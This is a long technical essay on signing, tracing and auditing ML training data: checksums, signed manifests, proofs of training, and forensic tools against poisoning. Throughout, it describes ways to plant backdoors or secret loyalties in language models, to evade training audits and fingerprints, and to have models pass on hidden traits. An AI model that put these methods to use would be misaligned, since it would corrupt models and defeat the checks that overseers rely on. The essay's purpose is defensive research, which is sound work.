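Croissant is a format for describing machine-learning datasets, maintained by the industry group MLCommons. The *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) allows a SHA-256 checksum for each file and strongly recommends one for datasets with version numbers. An archive of a million photographs gets a single checksum. The specification advises against checksums for files that their publisher still updates. In its example, a file of this year's stock prices gets a checksum only when the year is over. Until then, an intruder's edits look like ordinary updates. Publishing a new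 file each day, as in another of the specification's examples, avoids this problem.

Several examples in the specification give "SHA-256" values with 32 or 40 hexadecimal characters instead of 64. A publisher who copied these examples would produce checksums that always fail or that users learn to ignore.

Version 1.1 of the Croissant format also lets a publisher record detailed provenance, such as which dataset another one came from, which crawl produced a file, or which annotator gave each label. MLCommons (2026) presents this as a way for autonomous software to interpret and reuse datasets. But anyone who can edit the description can falsely credit a file to Common Crawl, so a program should not act on such a statement unless a trusted party has signed the description. The format is spreading. CKAN, a widely used program for running data portals, can now produce Croissant descriptions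 automatically, according to the ODI, a British organisation that promotes open data.

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, could supply the missing signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes one signed manifest that lists the hashes of many related files and can include datasets along with a model. The signer can use Sigstore, an ordinary certificate or a bare key. However, the manifest treats a dataset as just another set of files and does not record which data trained the model. The paper leaves training-data sources to future additions.

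The format's software hashes whole files or fixed parts of them, called shards. With 1 GB shards, the default in the tests by Meiklejohn and colleagues, a user could trace one altered record only to a group of about 244,000 records of 4 KiB. A curator can make the altered record easier to find by placing a file of leaf hashes in the same folder as the data and the Croissant description, and signing the folder. The signature then covers the description and every leaf hash, but the user needs another program to compare the records with the hashes.

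Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* lists datasets as a future extension of model signing. A 2025 talk at SciPy, a scientific computing conference, described putting datasets and models into a single manifest. A 2026 Internet-Draft by Sharif proposes signed attestations of training corpora, but it is one person's proposal and not an adopted standard.

Hubs have made more progress with signing models than datasets. NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI, and Meiklejohn and colleagues report working with Kaggle, another hub, to add model signing there. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads with keys they manage themselves, but studies from 2023 and 2024 found that fewer than 2% of its models used this option. The Python Package Index dropped a similar option in 2023, after few publishers used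 it and many of the signatures could not be checked. The low use of optional signing suggests that dataset signing will remain rare unless hubs make it automatic.

### What official guidance recommends

Agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued the May 2025 guidance on securing AI data. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

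The NSA's guidance *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends checksums and cryptographic hashes for detecting changes to data in storage and transit. For authentication, it separately recommends signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign their revision. If an employee corrects 50 labels, for example, that employee should sign the correction, so that an auditor who later finds a wrong label knows whom to ask.

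The agencies also recommend the following:

- Organisations should sign a dataset when they take it in, and keep a signed, append-only record of later changes.
- Before each training run, they should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, they should stop the run and audit the whole database.
- Curators of link lists should attach a hash to the raw data behind every link, and download the data again from time to time to look for changes.
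- Organisations that can't examine web-crawled datasets properly should not use them until some trust infrastructure exists.

Except for link lists, a curator could follow this advice by putting a single signature on the whole dataset. The recommended audit would then have to cover every record.

The NSA document also recommends signatures that resist quantum computers. Sigstore's default signature type, the elliptic-curve scheme ECDSA, does not meet this recommendation. VAMP's certificates could meet it if the authorities issued them for newer schemes such as ML-DSA.

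Some of the recommended statements go beyond what a signer can know. The agencies want curators to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material at publication. No curator can establish that for a billion web pages. The agencies also want dataset users to ask providers to certify that their data contain no *known* compromised material. A curator can compare the dataset's hashes with a published list of bad records and honestly sign a narrower version of that statement that names the list and its date.

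## Checking that the signed data were the data trained on

A developer can sign a dataset of a billion film reviews, keep it unaltered on disk, and train a model on another copy that contains 250 poisoned reviews. The signed dataset will still pass every check, because the signature doesn't cover what the training program read. Sentry hashes records as they enter GPU memory, but outsiders have to trust the developer to run it and report the result.

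A customer or regulator therefore needs evidence that links the dataset's root to the finished model. Training is a long series of steps, each of which computes new weights (the numbers that make up the model) from the old weights and one minibatch:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient on the minibatch

Each training step uses a minibatch to compute the gradient, which shows how the model's error changes with each weight, and then updates the weights. An auditor can check a step in the same ways as a filter: by repeating the work, with a mathematical proof or with trusted hardware. To repeat a step, the auditor needs the old weights, the minibatch and the training program, and can then compare the result with the recorded new weights. Repeating a whole training run usually takes too much computation, so auditors repeat only a sample of steps.

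### Tying the order of the data to the dataset

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term *proof of training data* for a procedure that shows an auditor which data produced a model. The procedure builds on *proof of learning*, an earlier idea for showing that somebody did the work of training a model. To prove which data it used, the developer gives the auditor the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

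The dataset itself determines the random seed for the run:

seed = H(H(record 1) ‖ H(record 2) ‖ … ‖ H(record n) ‖ r)

Here r is a 32-bit number that the developer picks, which allows several experiments on the same data. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the records. Changing one bit of one record gives a completely different order, so a developer can't swap in another dataset afterwards and keep the same run. The auditor needs only the leaf hashes to recompute the seed. Choi and colleagues suggest using a Merkle tree, whose signed root could replace the list of hashes.

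To check that the developer followed this order, the auditor looks for signs of recent memorisation. A model does unusually well on records it has just seen, and the effect fades as training continues. For each record, the auditor subtracts the model's error on that record from its average error on data held out of training. In a run of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, this difference was on average largest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the records. Testing 1% of the records this way takes about 1.3% as much compute as the training run.

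The test can expose a developer who skipped declared records, but it can't find undeclared ones because the auditor doesn't know which texts to try. Large additions leave other traces, such as an unusually big change in the weights between two checkpoints, and the auditor can repeat the training between those checkpoints to check. The smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tested was 5% of the data between two checkpoints. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used against their largest model would make up less than 0.1% of that amount of data. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

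### Repeating sampled intervals

*OVIG* deals with a model owner who pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model. The owner first publishes Merkle roots of the dataset and the starting model, together with the training rules and random seeds. This fixes every minibatch in advance. The check then works as follows:

1. The provider trains the model and saves its state every *s* steps.
2. The provider posts a Merkle root of the saved states, and another of the finished model, on a blockchain.
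3. A public random value that nobody could have known earlier selects some of the intervals between saved states.
4. Each member of a committee loads the state at the start of a selected interval, repeats its steps with the declared minibatches, and compares the outcome with the state saved at the end.

Different GPUs round numbers differently, so even an honest provider's result won't match exactly. OVIG therefore allows gradient differences of up to three times those measured when honest training was repeated on ten types of GPU. In tests on four models, 200 of 1,000 intervals were tampered with. OVIG rejected all 200 and none of the rest, even when the provider had changed only one token of the declared input. A subtler attack, which nudges chosen predictions of the language model Qwen3-4B, never succeeded against OVIG. It succeeded 86% of the time against a check based on Choi and colleagues'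 memorisation test, as often as with no check at all.

These results apply to intervals that the committee opens. In the paper's main cost example, a run of a million steps has 500 intervals of 2,000 steps, and a committee of five repeats 25 of them, which adds 14.3% to the computation. A provider who puts poisoned records in one interval has a 5% chance of being caught, or about a 40% chance if the records are spread over ten intervals.

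OVIG uses a deposit to compensate for tampering that its checks can miss. The provider loses the whole deposit if any check fails. In the example the deposit is $493, and a provider who tampers with one interval has an expected loss of about $25, which wouldn't deter anyone who badly wants a backdoor. By the paper's formula, the deposit must rise by about $21 for each dollar that an undetected backdoor is worth to the provider. The owner would have to guess that value beforehand.

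A failed check identifies the interval but not which records the provider replaced. With minibatches of 64, an interval of 2,000 steps covers 128,000 records. Checking single steps would narrow this down, but the provider would have to save the state after every step. For the 25 million weights trained in the example, that would take 91 TiB of storage instead of 46 GiB. Training all four billion weights of the model would need about 160 times as much in either case.

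### A fingerprint after every step

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) avoid storing whole states by recording a short fingerprint of the weights before and after every step. To compute it, the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix of random numbers with far fewer columns, then hashes the result.

For example, if the multiplication reduces a row of 2,000 weights to 20 numbers, a cheat has to change at least 21 weights in that row, in a coordinated way, to leave all 20 numbers the same. The multiplication is fast enough to run at every step, whereas copying and hashing all the weights of a two-billion-parameter model would mean processing about 8 GB each time.

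Each entry in the training record contains the fingerprints, hashes of the minibatch, a hash of the optimiser state (the running averages that many training methods keep alongside the weights), a hash of the previous entry, and a signature. After recording a step's results, the program computes a pseudorandom number from them to decide whether to repeat the step. It repeats about 1% of steps, and the trainer can't predict which ones. All of this happens on the trainer's machine, so an outside verifier only has to read the finished record, which takes one processor core and little memory.

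Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest model took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more GPU memory.

They report near-certain detection of undeclared data in the amounts that poisoning attacks need, but they spread the tampering evenly over the run. If a trainer cheats in *k* steps, the chance of repeating at least one of them is 1 − 0.99<sup>k</sup>. For 250 poisoned documents, the chance is 92% if each is in a separate step, about 10% if the attacker packs them into ten steps, and 1% if they are all in one. Repeating more steps would raise these chances but take more compute.

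The mathematical guarantee is also weak against a cheat who designs a change to evade the fingerprint. When the program repeats a step, it compares the fingerprint, the full optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight. If the cheat alters only 21 of two billion weights without changing the fingerprint or optimiser state, the chance of detection is about one in ten billion. The evidence that the check can catch such attacks therefore comes from experiments. Liu and Sharma used an optimiser to search for harmful changes to a 100-million-parameter model that would escape the fingerprint, but the fingerprint caught every altered model they report.

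### Showing that a text was not used

The fingerprint after each step must match the fingerprint before the next, from the known starting weights to the released model, so the trainer could not have run an extra step without recording it. If the chain is sound, then the list of minibatches is complete and a text that appears in none of them was not used in training, a conclusion that Choi and colleagues' method can't support.

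To make the list searchable, the program also hashes every run of *L* consecutive tokens in each minibatch. With *L* = 32, the setting in Liu and Sharma's sample code, a 100-token paragraph has 69 such runs. A newspaper could compute the same hashes for its article and look for matches. The search finds only exact wording, so a trainer could hide the paragraph from it by replacing the 32nd, 64th and 96th tokens, which would leave no run of 32 intact.

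Verifying a claim that data were not used also requires open training, in which the verifier can see the data and the procedure. The verifier needs the starting weights too, because they may come from a model already trained on the article. The training program must be small, because a trainer could otherwise hide text in it instead of in the minibatches.

The most doubtful assumption is that the trainer cannot extract the signing keys from the recording software or alter the program. The software runs on a computer that the trainer controls, and its only protection is that its code has been deliberately scrambled. Liu and Sharma had an AI agent, Kimi K3, try to break it, and the agent failed after eight hours, but they did not commission a full professional audit. The test offers little reassurance, because a dishonest company would have months and could use several agents. Their design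 can also use a cryptographic proof that the recording software ran correctly, but the version they measured uses the scrambled program because it is faster.

### From a minibatch back to the altered record

Suppose a developer trains on a billion signed reviews in minibatches of 64, and the training record holds one hash for each review used. An auditor compares the record with the signed dataset and finds that step 48,213 doesn't match:

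1. The auditor uses the published seed to work out which 64 reviews belong in step 48,213.
2. The auditor looks up their leaf hashes in the signed dataset and compares them with the 64 hashes in the training record. The 37th is different, and it belongs to review 512,040,777.
3. An inclusion proof of 30 hashes confirms that the leaf hash for review 512,040,777 is part of the signed dataset.
4. The auditor asks the developer for the version it trained on, hashes it to confirm that it is the one in the record, and compares it with the signed original.

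One hash per minibatch would use less space, but after a mismatch the auditor couldn't tell which of the 64 reviews differed until the developer produced the minibatch. Liu and Sharma's token hashes can serve the same purpose as hashes of single reviews, but the auditor has to convert the signed text to tokens first.

This comparison covers every step, so it finds even one altered review, provided the training record is honest. A developer who trains on a poisoned review but records the hash of the original will pass the comparison. The auditor can then detect the fraud only by repeating the step, which narrows it to that step's 64 reviews. The auditor can't recover the poisoned text from the training record, which doesn't contain it.

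### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof can cover every training step instead of a sample of them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes one that starts from the dataset's Merkle root and a hash of the starting model. For each step, the trainer proves that the minibatch's records belong to the dataset with that root and that the new weights result from training on them by the declared rules. Hashes of the weights link each step to the next. The trainer combines the step proofs into a single proof of 4 to 6 MB, which anyone can check in under 200 milliseconds.

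The method applies to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. For a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, a LoRA of rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls such fine-tuning the natural starting point for training proofs because the large base model stays fixed.

Even so, proving each step takes 17 to 31 seconds, and one machine would need two to four days to prove 10,000 steps. The paper also contains long passages on unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing, which is a reason to treat its figures with some caution.

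Proving ordinary training takes much longer. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system, Kaizen, that needs about 15 minutes per step for a fairly small image model. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take more than six months. Liang and colleagues therefore prove an easier claim, that a model reaches a certain score on texts the auditor picks after the developer has committed to the weights. Their proof doesn't show which data produced the model.

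These proofs are better at preventing a substitution than at locating one. A trainer whose copy of a record has been altered can't complete the proof for the step that uses it, because the record's hash no longer leads to the root. The trainer can then tell which record was altered, but an outsider can tell only that there is no valid proof.

*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) adds a check for data owners. A bank commits to the customer records it allows others to use, and the trainer proves both that each training step was correct and whether each record is on the bank's list. The check takes 4.5 milliseconds and 20 KB per record, or 52 days on one machine and 20 TB for a billion records. The system handles only linear and logistic regression, two simple statistical models. It also uses one commitment to prove the training and another to check the list,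 and does not yet prove that both cover the same data.

The table compares the main approaches.

| Method | Committed | Who checks | Reported cost | A failed check points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | record hashes, through the seed | an auditor who sees the data and weights | 1.3% of training, plus any repeated segments | the steps between two checkpoints |
| *OVIG* | roots of the dataset and saved states | a committee with an honest majority | 14.3% more computation | an interval, such as 2,000 steps |
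| Liu and Sharma | hashes of every minibatch, fingerprints of every state | software on the trainer's machine, then anyone | up to 19% more time | a minibatch or a repeated step |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | roots of the dataset, hashes of the weights | anyone | 17–31 seconds of proving per step | the run as a whole |

### Can a false dataset be made to fit?

Repeating training steps proves little if a developer can find other, legitimate data that would have produced the same weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) argued that this is possible because each minibatch affects the model only through its average gradient, and two different minibatches can have nearly the same average. A developer accused of using a newspaper's articles could then present a training history without them and attribute any small mismatch to rounding.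 The paper proved that such substitute minibatches almost certainly exist if the minibatches are large enough and the developer has an unlimited supply of data.

Baluta and colleagues replied that a run repeated with the same hardware, software and seeds should match exactly, so any mismatch is evidence of fraud. They showed that existing forgery methods can't produce an exact match. But an auditor often doesn't have the original hardware and so has to tolerate some error.

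Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, compared the errors from repeating honest training steps with those from forged minibatches, using four small models with up to 5.7 million parameters. At standard precision, replacing a whole minibatch gave errors at least 10,000 times larger than repeating honest steps did. With bfloat16, a less precise number format, they were still at least 100 times larger.

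Replacing one record in a minibatch of 100 is harder to detect. With bfloat16, the resulting error was sometimes no larger than the error from honest training. But the error varied widely during training, and a forger has to replace the record every time it appears.

Suliman and colleagues also asked whether different data can produce exactly the same gradient. For the simple networks they analysed, two different single records can't, but larger minibatches can have infinitely many exact substitutes. The substitutes they constructed were not valid images, because their pixel values could fall outside the permitted range. They suspect that finding valid ones is computationally infeasible but have not proved it.

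The known methods therefore don't fool an auditor who has measured honest errors carefully. Measuring them takes some work because they can vary with the hardware. In one test, they were about ten times larger when the auditor used a different type of GPU from the developer's. The auditor has to set a limit high enough to accept honest developers but low enough to prevent forgery.

A developer who has to publish the dataset's root before training has far less opportunity to forge a training history. If the root also determines the order of the records, as in Choi and colleagues' scheme, the developer can't look for convenient substitutes after seeing the weights. The dispute matters most when a developer made no commitment before training and offers a training history only after someone complains.

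## Harmful data that pass every signature check

A model may have a backdoor even if its developer signed the dataset, trained on exactly that data and kept an honest record of the training run. A signature shows only that the data have not changed since somebody signed them, so data that were already harmful will still pass every later hash check. An outsider may have planted the harmful text before the first signature, an employee with the right to sign may have added it, or a compromised model may have generated it.

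### Text poisoned before anyone signed it

When a crawler signs a page that already contains an attacker's text, the developer depends on filters that examine the text itself.

IAPS calculates how accurate such a filter would have to be. It assumes a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and an attack that needs 250 poisoned documents of 1,150 tokens each. If the filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to submit 1,000 times as many, or 250,000, which would make up only 0.0003% of the training text. The calculation also assumes that the filter never rejects good text. If it rejected 0.1% of good records, a developer filtering a billion of them would lose about a million.

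Some poisoned data contain nothing that a filter could recognise. IAPS cites the Phantom Transfer experiment, in which a language model was told exactly how the attack worked and still failed to pick out the poisoned samples. In other research, a model learned both a trigger and a harmful behaviour by generalising from training data that contained neither. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of a paper on models that covertly serve one person or organisation, adds that an attacker can split the poisoned data between early and late training so that each part looks harmless on its own.

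### Insiders with the right to sign

If an employee signs poisoned data with their own key, the signature is genuine and the log will record that an authorised person approved the data. If a thief signs with a stolen key, the key's owner can disown the signature.

IAPS rates insiders as moderately likely attackers. Most fine-tuning data come from private sources, so an attacker usually needs inside access to poison them. The attacker can use that access to study the filters first. IAPS thinks companies probably vet these data less strictly than web text because the companies expect poisoning to come from outside.

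Senior staff are a particular problem because they can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* likewise names company leaders and state actors as its greatest concerns. Junior researchers have less authority but work directly with the data and training programs.

IAPS recommends that no single person be able to change a dataset or a filter. For this to work, a second person has to look at the data. If an insider hides 250 poisoned examples in a batch of 100,000, a colleague who reads 1,000 at random has a 92% chance of seeing at least one, but may not recognise it as harmful.

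An insider can also weaken the filter instead of altering the data. The signed statement that the filter ran would still be true. IAPS suggests canary testing, in which staff plant known malicious samples and check that the filter catches them. The people who maintain the filter shouldn't know which samples were planted, or a dishonest maintainer could make it catch only those. IAPS also proposes dividing the filtering among separate teams, but concedes that this lowers productivity and gives more power to the few people who understand the whole process.

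Signatures make a guilty insider easier to find once the tampering is discovered. If all employees sign their own changes, investigators may trace 250 bad records to one account. This should deter some employees, though perhaps not a foreign agent who expects to be gone before the discovery.

### Training data written by a compromised model

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. The program that generates the text can sign every sample, and the signatures will be valid even if the model that wrote the text is compromised.

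A compromised model may write obviously harmful examples, but it can also pass on its traits through text that looks harmless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every sample that was not a properly formatted list, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%.

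They then repeated the experiment with a model that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The copy trained on the remaining lists still gave malicious answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the control models.

The effect appeared only when both models started from the same base model or from closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a teacher and a student model start with the same weights and the teacher takes a small training step, training the student to imitate the teacher can't move the student in the opposite direction, whatever data the student is trained on.

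In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was fragile. In their main experiments, on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, it appeared with LoRA fine-tuning but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. With Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing, a preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. When they left the prompt out of the test, the same model's preference was only 12.9%.

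These findings don't contradict the proof, which gives the direction of the change but not its size. But they suggest that this kind of transfer is less dependable than the first results implied. Nief and colleagues could not examine why it works so well in OpenAI's models, because the company does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

IAPS considers it critical to record which model wrote each synthetic sample, and advises special caution with text written by the model being trained. Forethought raises the possibility that an attacker with access to a half-trained model could use it to design harmless-looking poison. It suggests that companies track and vet the origin of data generated midway through training before adding them. A signed record for each sample could contain the hash of the model's weights, the prompt and the time. If that model later proved to be compromised,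 the developer could look up every sample it had written.

A harmless habit has already spread through OpenAI's models in a similar way. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the models' frequent mentions of goblins to the training of a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, which rewarded playful language. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Such a habit can grow stronger and spread when developers reuse model-written answers for fine-tuning. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data of a later model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples that mentioned goblins. A list of numbers that carries a hidden preference has no such word to search for, so the developer would need a record of which model wrote it.

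### Provenance as one defence among several

IAPS includes provenance in two of its four defences, securing the infrastructure and auditing the data. It recommends storage that nobody can overwrite, a log of every change to the data, and a recorded source address and time for each web page. It also calls for research into how outside suppliers could prove the integrity of their data, for instance with cryptographic guarantees.

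Its other two defences are meant for poison that gets through. One is to examine the finished model, preferably including its weights, since IAPS doubts that questioning a model will uncover a backdoor. The other is to limit the harm a compromised model can do, by monitoring its output, isolating it from other systems and giving it only narrow tasks. IAPS considers all four defences underdeveloped.

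Forethought, in what it calls a rough research note, describes three levels of protection:

| | Audits of the trained model | Protection against swapping the model | Tamper-proof record of all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | yes | yes | yes |
| Plan B | yes | yes | no |
| Plan C | yes | no | no |

In January 2026, Forethought suspected that leading companies were at Plan C. It expects Plan B to eventually be insufficient and considers Plan A the best long-term solution. It would still give Plan B slightly more research effort than Plan A (55% versus 40%), because companies may have to rely on Plan B if AI advances quickly.

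In Plan A, the record prevents an attacker from adding untracked data. Any poison must therefore be somewhere in the record, where filters and auditors can look for it, so the record itself doesn't have to identify the poison. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret loyalties in government AI* supports keeping the data by describing an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. Only auditors with access to the weights and training data succeeded.

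### Tracing a bad record to its source

Provenance becomes more useful once somebody has found one harmful record. Suppose it came from a labelling firm that supplied 40,000 others. The developer can start by checking those 40,000 instead of a billion, and can remove them all if the firm can't explain what happened. The signature also makes it hard for the firm to deny supplying the record.

The main objection is that most web text has no accountable signer. The crawler's signature ties a comment to an address and a time, but not to a person. If an attacker posts 250 comments on 250 websites under different names, finding one doesn't help the developer find the other 249. Public institutions haven't filled this gap either. According to a blog post from the University of Southampton, the United Kingdom has capable regulators and standards bodies but no shared framework for securing data provenance.

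The objection is strongest for the huge web crawls used in early training. Fine-tuning data usually come from far fewer sources (contractors, employees and models), each of which could sign its data. Insiders and compromised models are also most likely to do damage during fine-tuning, so signed source records seem most worthwhile at that stage.

### Working backwards from harmful code

A developer may first learn of an attack when a user reports bad output. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, present CodeTracer, a tool that starts with a harmful suggestion from a code-completion model and looks for the training files behind it. It needs only the fine-tuning data, the user's prompt and the model's suggestion. It works in three stages:

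1. A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, describes the unsafe behaviour in a structured summary. The summary includes the harmful code, its general form and some possible disguises.
2. A smaller model converts the harmful code and every function in the training files into embeddings. Each file's score is that of its most similar function, and the 500 files with the highest scores go on a shortlist.
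3. GPT-4.1 compares each shortlisted file with the summary and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

Scoring functions separately makes it harder for an attacker to hide a few harmful lines in a long file.

Gao and colleagues collected 1,080,606 Python files from GitHub, but each fine-tuning set contained only 80,000 clean files and 20 poisoned ones. One attack used 140 poisoned files because it makes seven variants of each file. The attacks taught the model to insert one of three security flaws, such as switching off the check that a website is genuine. They succeeded on 17% to 89% of the target prompts. Twenty files are fewer than the roughly 50 examples that *The 'Sure' Trap* gave as a threshold for its backdoor.

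Across eight attacks and three flaws, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. The ten other methods compared always missed at least 17% and usually more than half. With 8 million clean files and the same number of poisoned ones, CodeTracer missed at most 2%. When attackers designed their files to evade CodeTracer, it missed at most 5%.

CodeTracer also wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test. That is less than 0.1% of the clean files, but the dataset had only 20 poisoned files, so most of the flagged files were clean. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* notes that the three flaws are common in ordinary code. Some of the wrongly flagged files may therefore contain these flaws by accident.

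A search took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33, or less than a tenth of a cent for each shortlisted file, which seems low if GPT-4.1 reads every file in full. Gao and colleagues also report that accuracy stayed high with up to 320 poisoned files, or seven times as many for the attack with variants. The second figure is hard to interpret because it would mean 2,240 files, far more than a shortlist of 500 can hold, so they must have used a longer list for that test.

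CodeTracer works only if the training files contain the same unsafe behaviour as the model's output. It would have nothing to match if the model had learned the behaviour from lists of numbers.

### Adding signed source records to the search

Gao and colleagues don't use signatures, but signed source records could help separate the poisoned files from the innocent ones. Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model on 80,020 files from public repositories and has signed each file's hash, repository, uploader and date. A user then reports a harmful suggestion. The investigation could go as follows:

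1. Staff give the model the same prompt and confirm that it makes the suggestion. Gao and colleagues warn that an attacker could invent a report, for instance to get good data removed.
2. CodeTracer flags 60 files.
3. Staff hash the 60 files and compare the results with the signed hashes. A mismatch would mean that somebody altered the file after the company signed it. Here all 60 match, so any harmful code was there before the signature.
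4. Staff group the files by repository and find that 18 came from one repository that supplied only 40 files in all. If CodeTracer had flagged files at random, it would have flagged about 0.03 from a repository of that size.
5. They inspect the repository's other 22 files and everything else from the same uploader.

The last step could uncover poison for a different backdoor, which CodeTracer would miss because it searches only for the behaviour in the report. Grouping would help much less if the attacker had spread the 20 poisoned files over 20 repositories.

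### What to do about an altered block

If a block fails its hash check, the developer can replace it with a backup copy that matches the signed hash. IAPS recommends keeping copies in several locations and rehashing them periodically. Regular checks also help date the change. If a block passed on 1 June and failed on 1 July, investigators need only examine the access logs between those dates. Investigators should also keep the altered version, because comparing it with the original may reveal what the attacker wanted.

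If a record was already harmful when somebody signed it, there is no clean signed copy to restore, so the developer has to delete the record.

The developer then looks for more altered or harmful records. Comparing all the leaf hashes finds every block that changed after signing. To find records that were harmful from the start, the developer can search the same source and use the harmful text to search for similar records elsewhere.

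The developer then has to find out which models were trained on the record. A complete training log, such as the one Liu and Sharma propose, can show that a model was not trained on the record. Without such a log, the developer should assume that any model trained since the block last passed a check may have been trained on the altered version.

| When the model read the harmful record | Reasonable response |
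|---|---|
| never | keep the model |
| during fine-tuning | repeat the fine-tuning without the record |
| during the original training | retrain, or restrict and monitor the model |

Repeating the fine-tuning is usually practical. When Gao and colleagues removed the files CodeTracer flagged, the attacks' success rate fell to 3% or less.

Repeating the original training of a large model costs far more, and going back to an earlier checkpoint may save little. If 250 poisoned records are scattered at random through a single pass over the data, the model will on average reach the first one after 0.4% of the run. A developer who restarted from a checkpoint before that point would have to repeat nearly all of the training. A single altered record would on average appear halfway through the run, but one record is much less likely to have created a backdoor.

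Further training takes less compute but may not remove a backdoor. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites research in which hidden behaviours survived safety training. Forethought lists as an open question whether a defender can train out a hidden loyalty without knowing its trigger.

OpenAI faced a mild version of this choice with GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause of the goblins. According to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention them. This is reasonable for a harmless, visible habit, but a backdoored model might not follow such an instruction once the trigger appears.

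Retraining is easier to justify when the model handles sensitive work or the number of harmful records is close to the number known attacks need. The attacks that Gao and colleagues tested needed only 20 files, so even a few harmful records in fine-tuning data deserve attention. The developer also has to check any other models trained on text the affected model generated, and can find them only if somebody recorded which model produced each sample.
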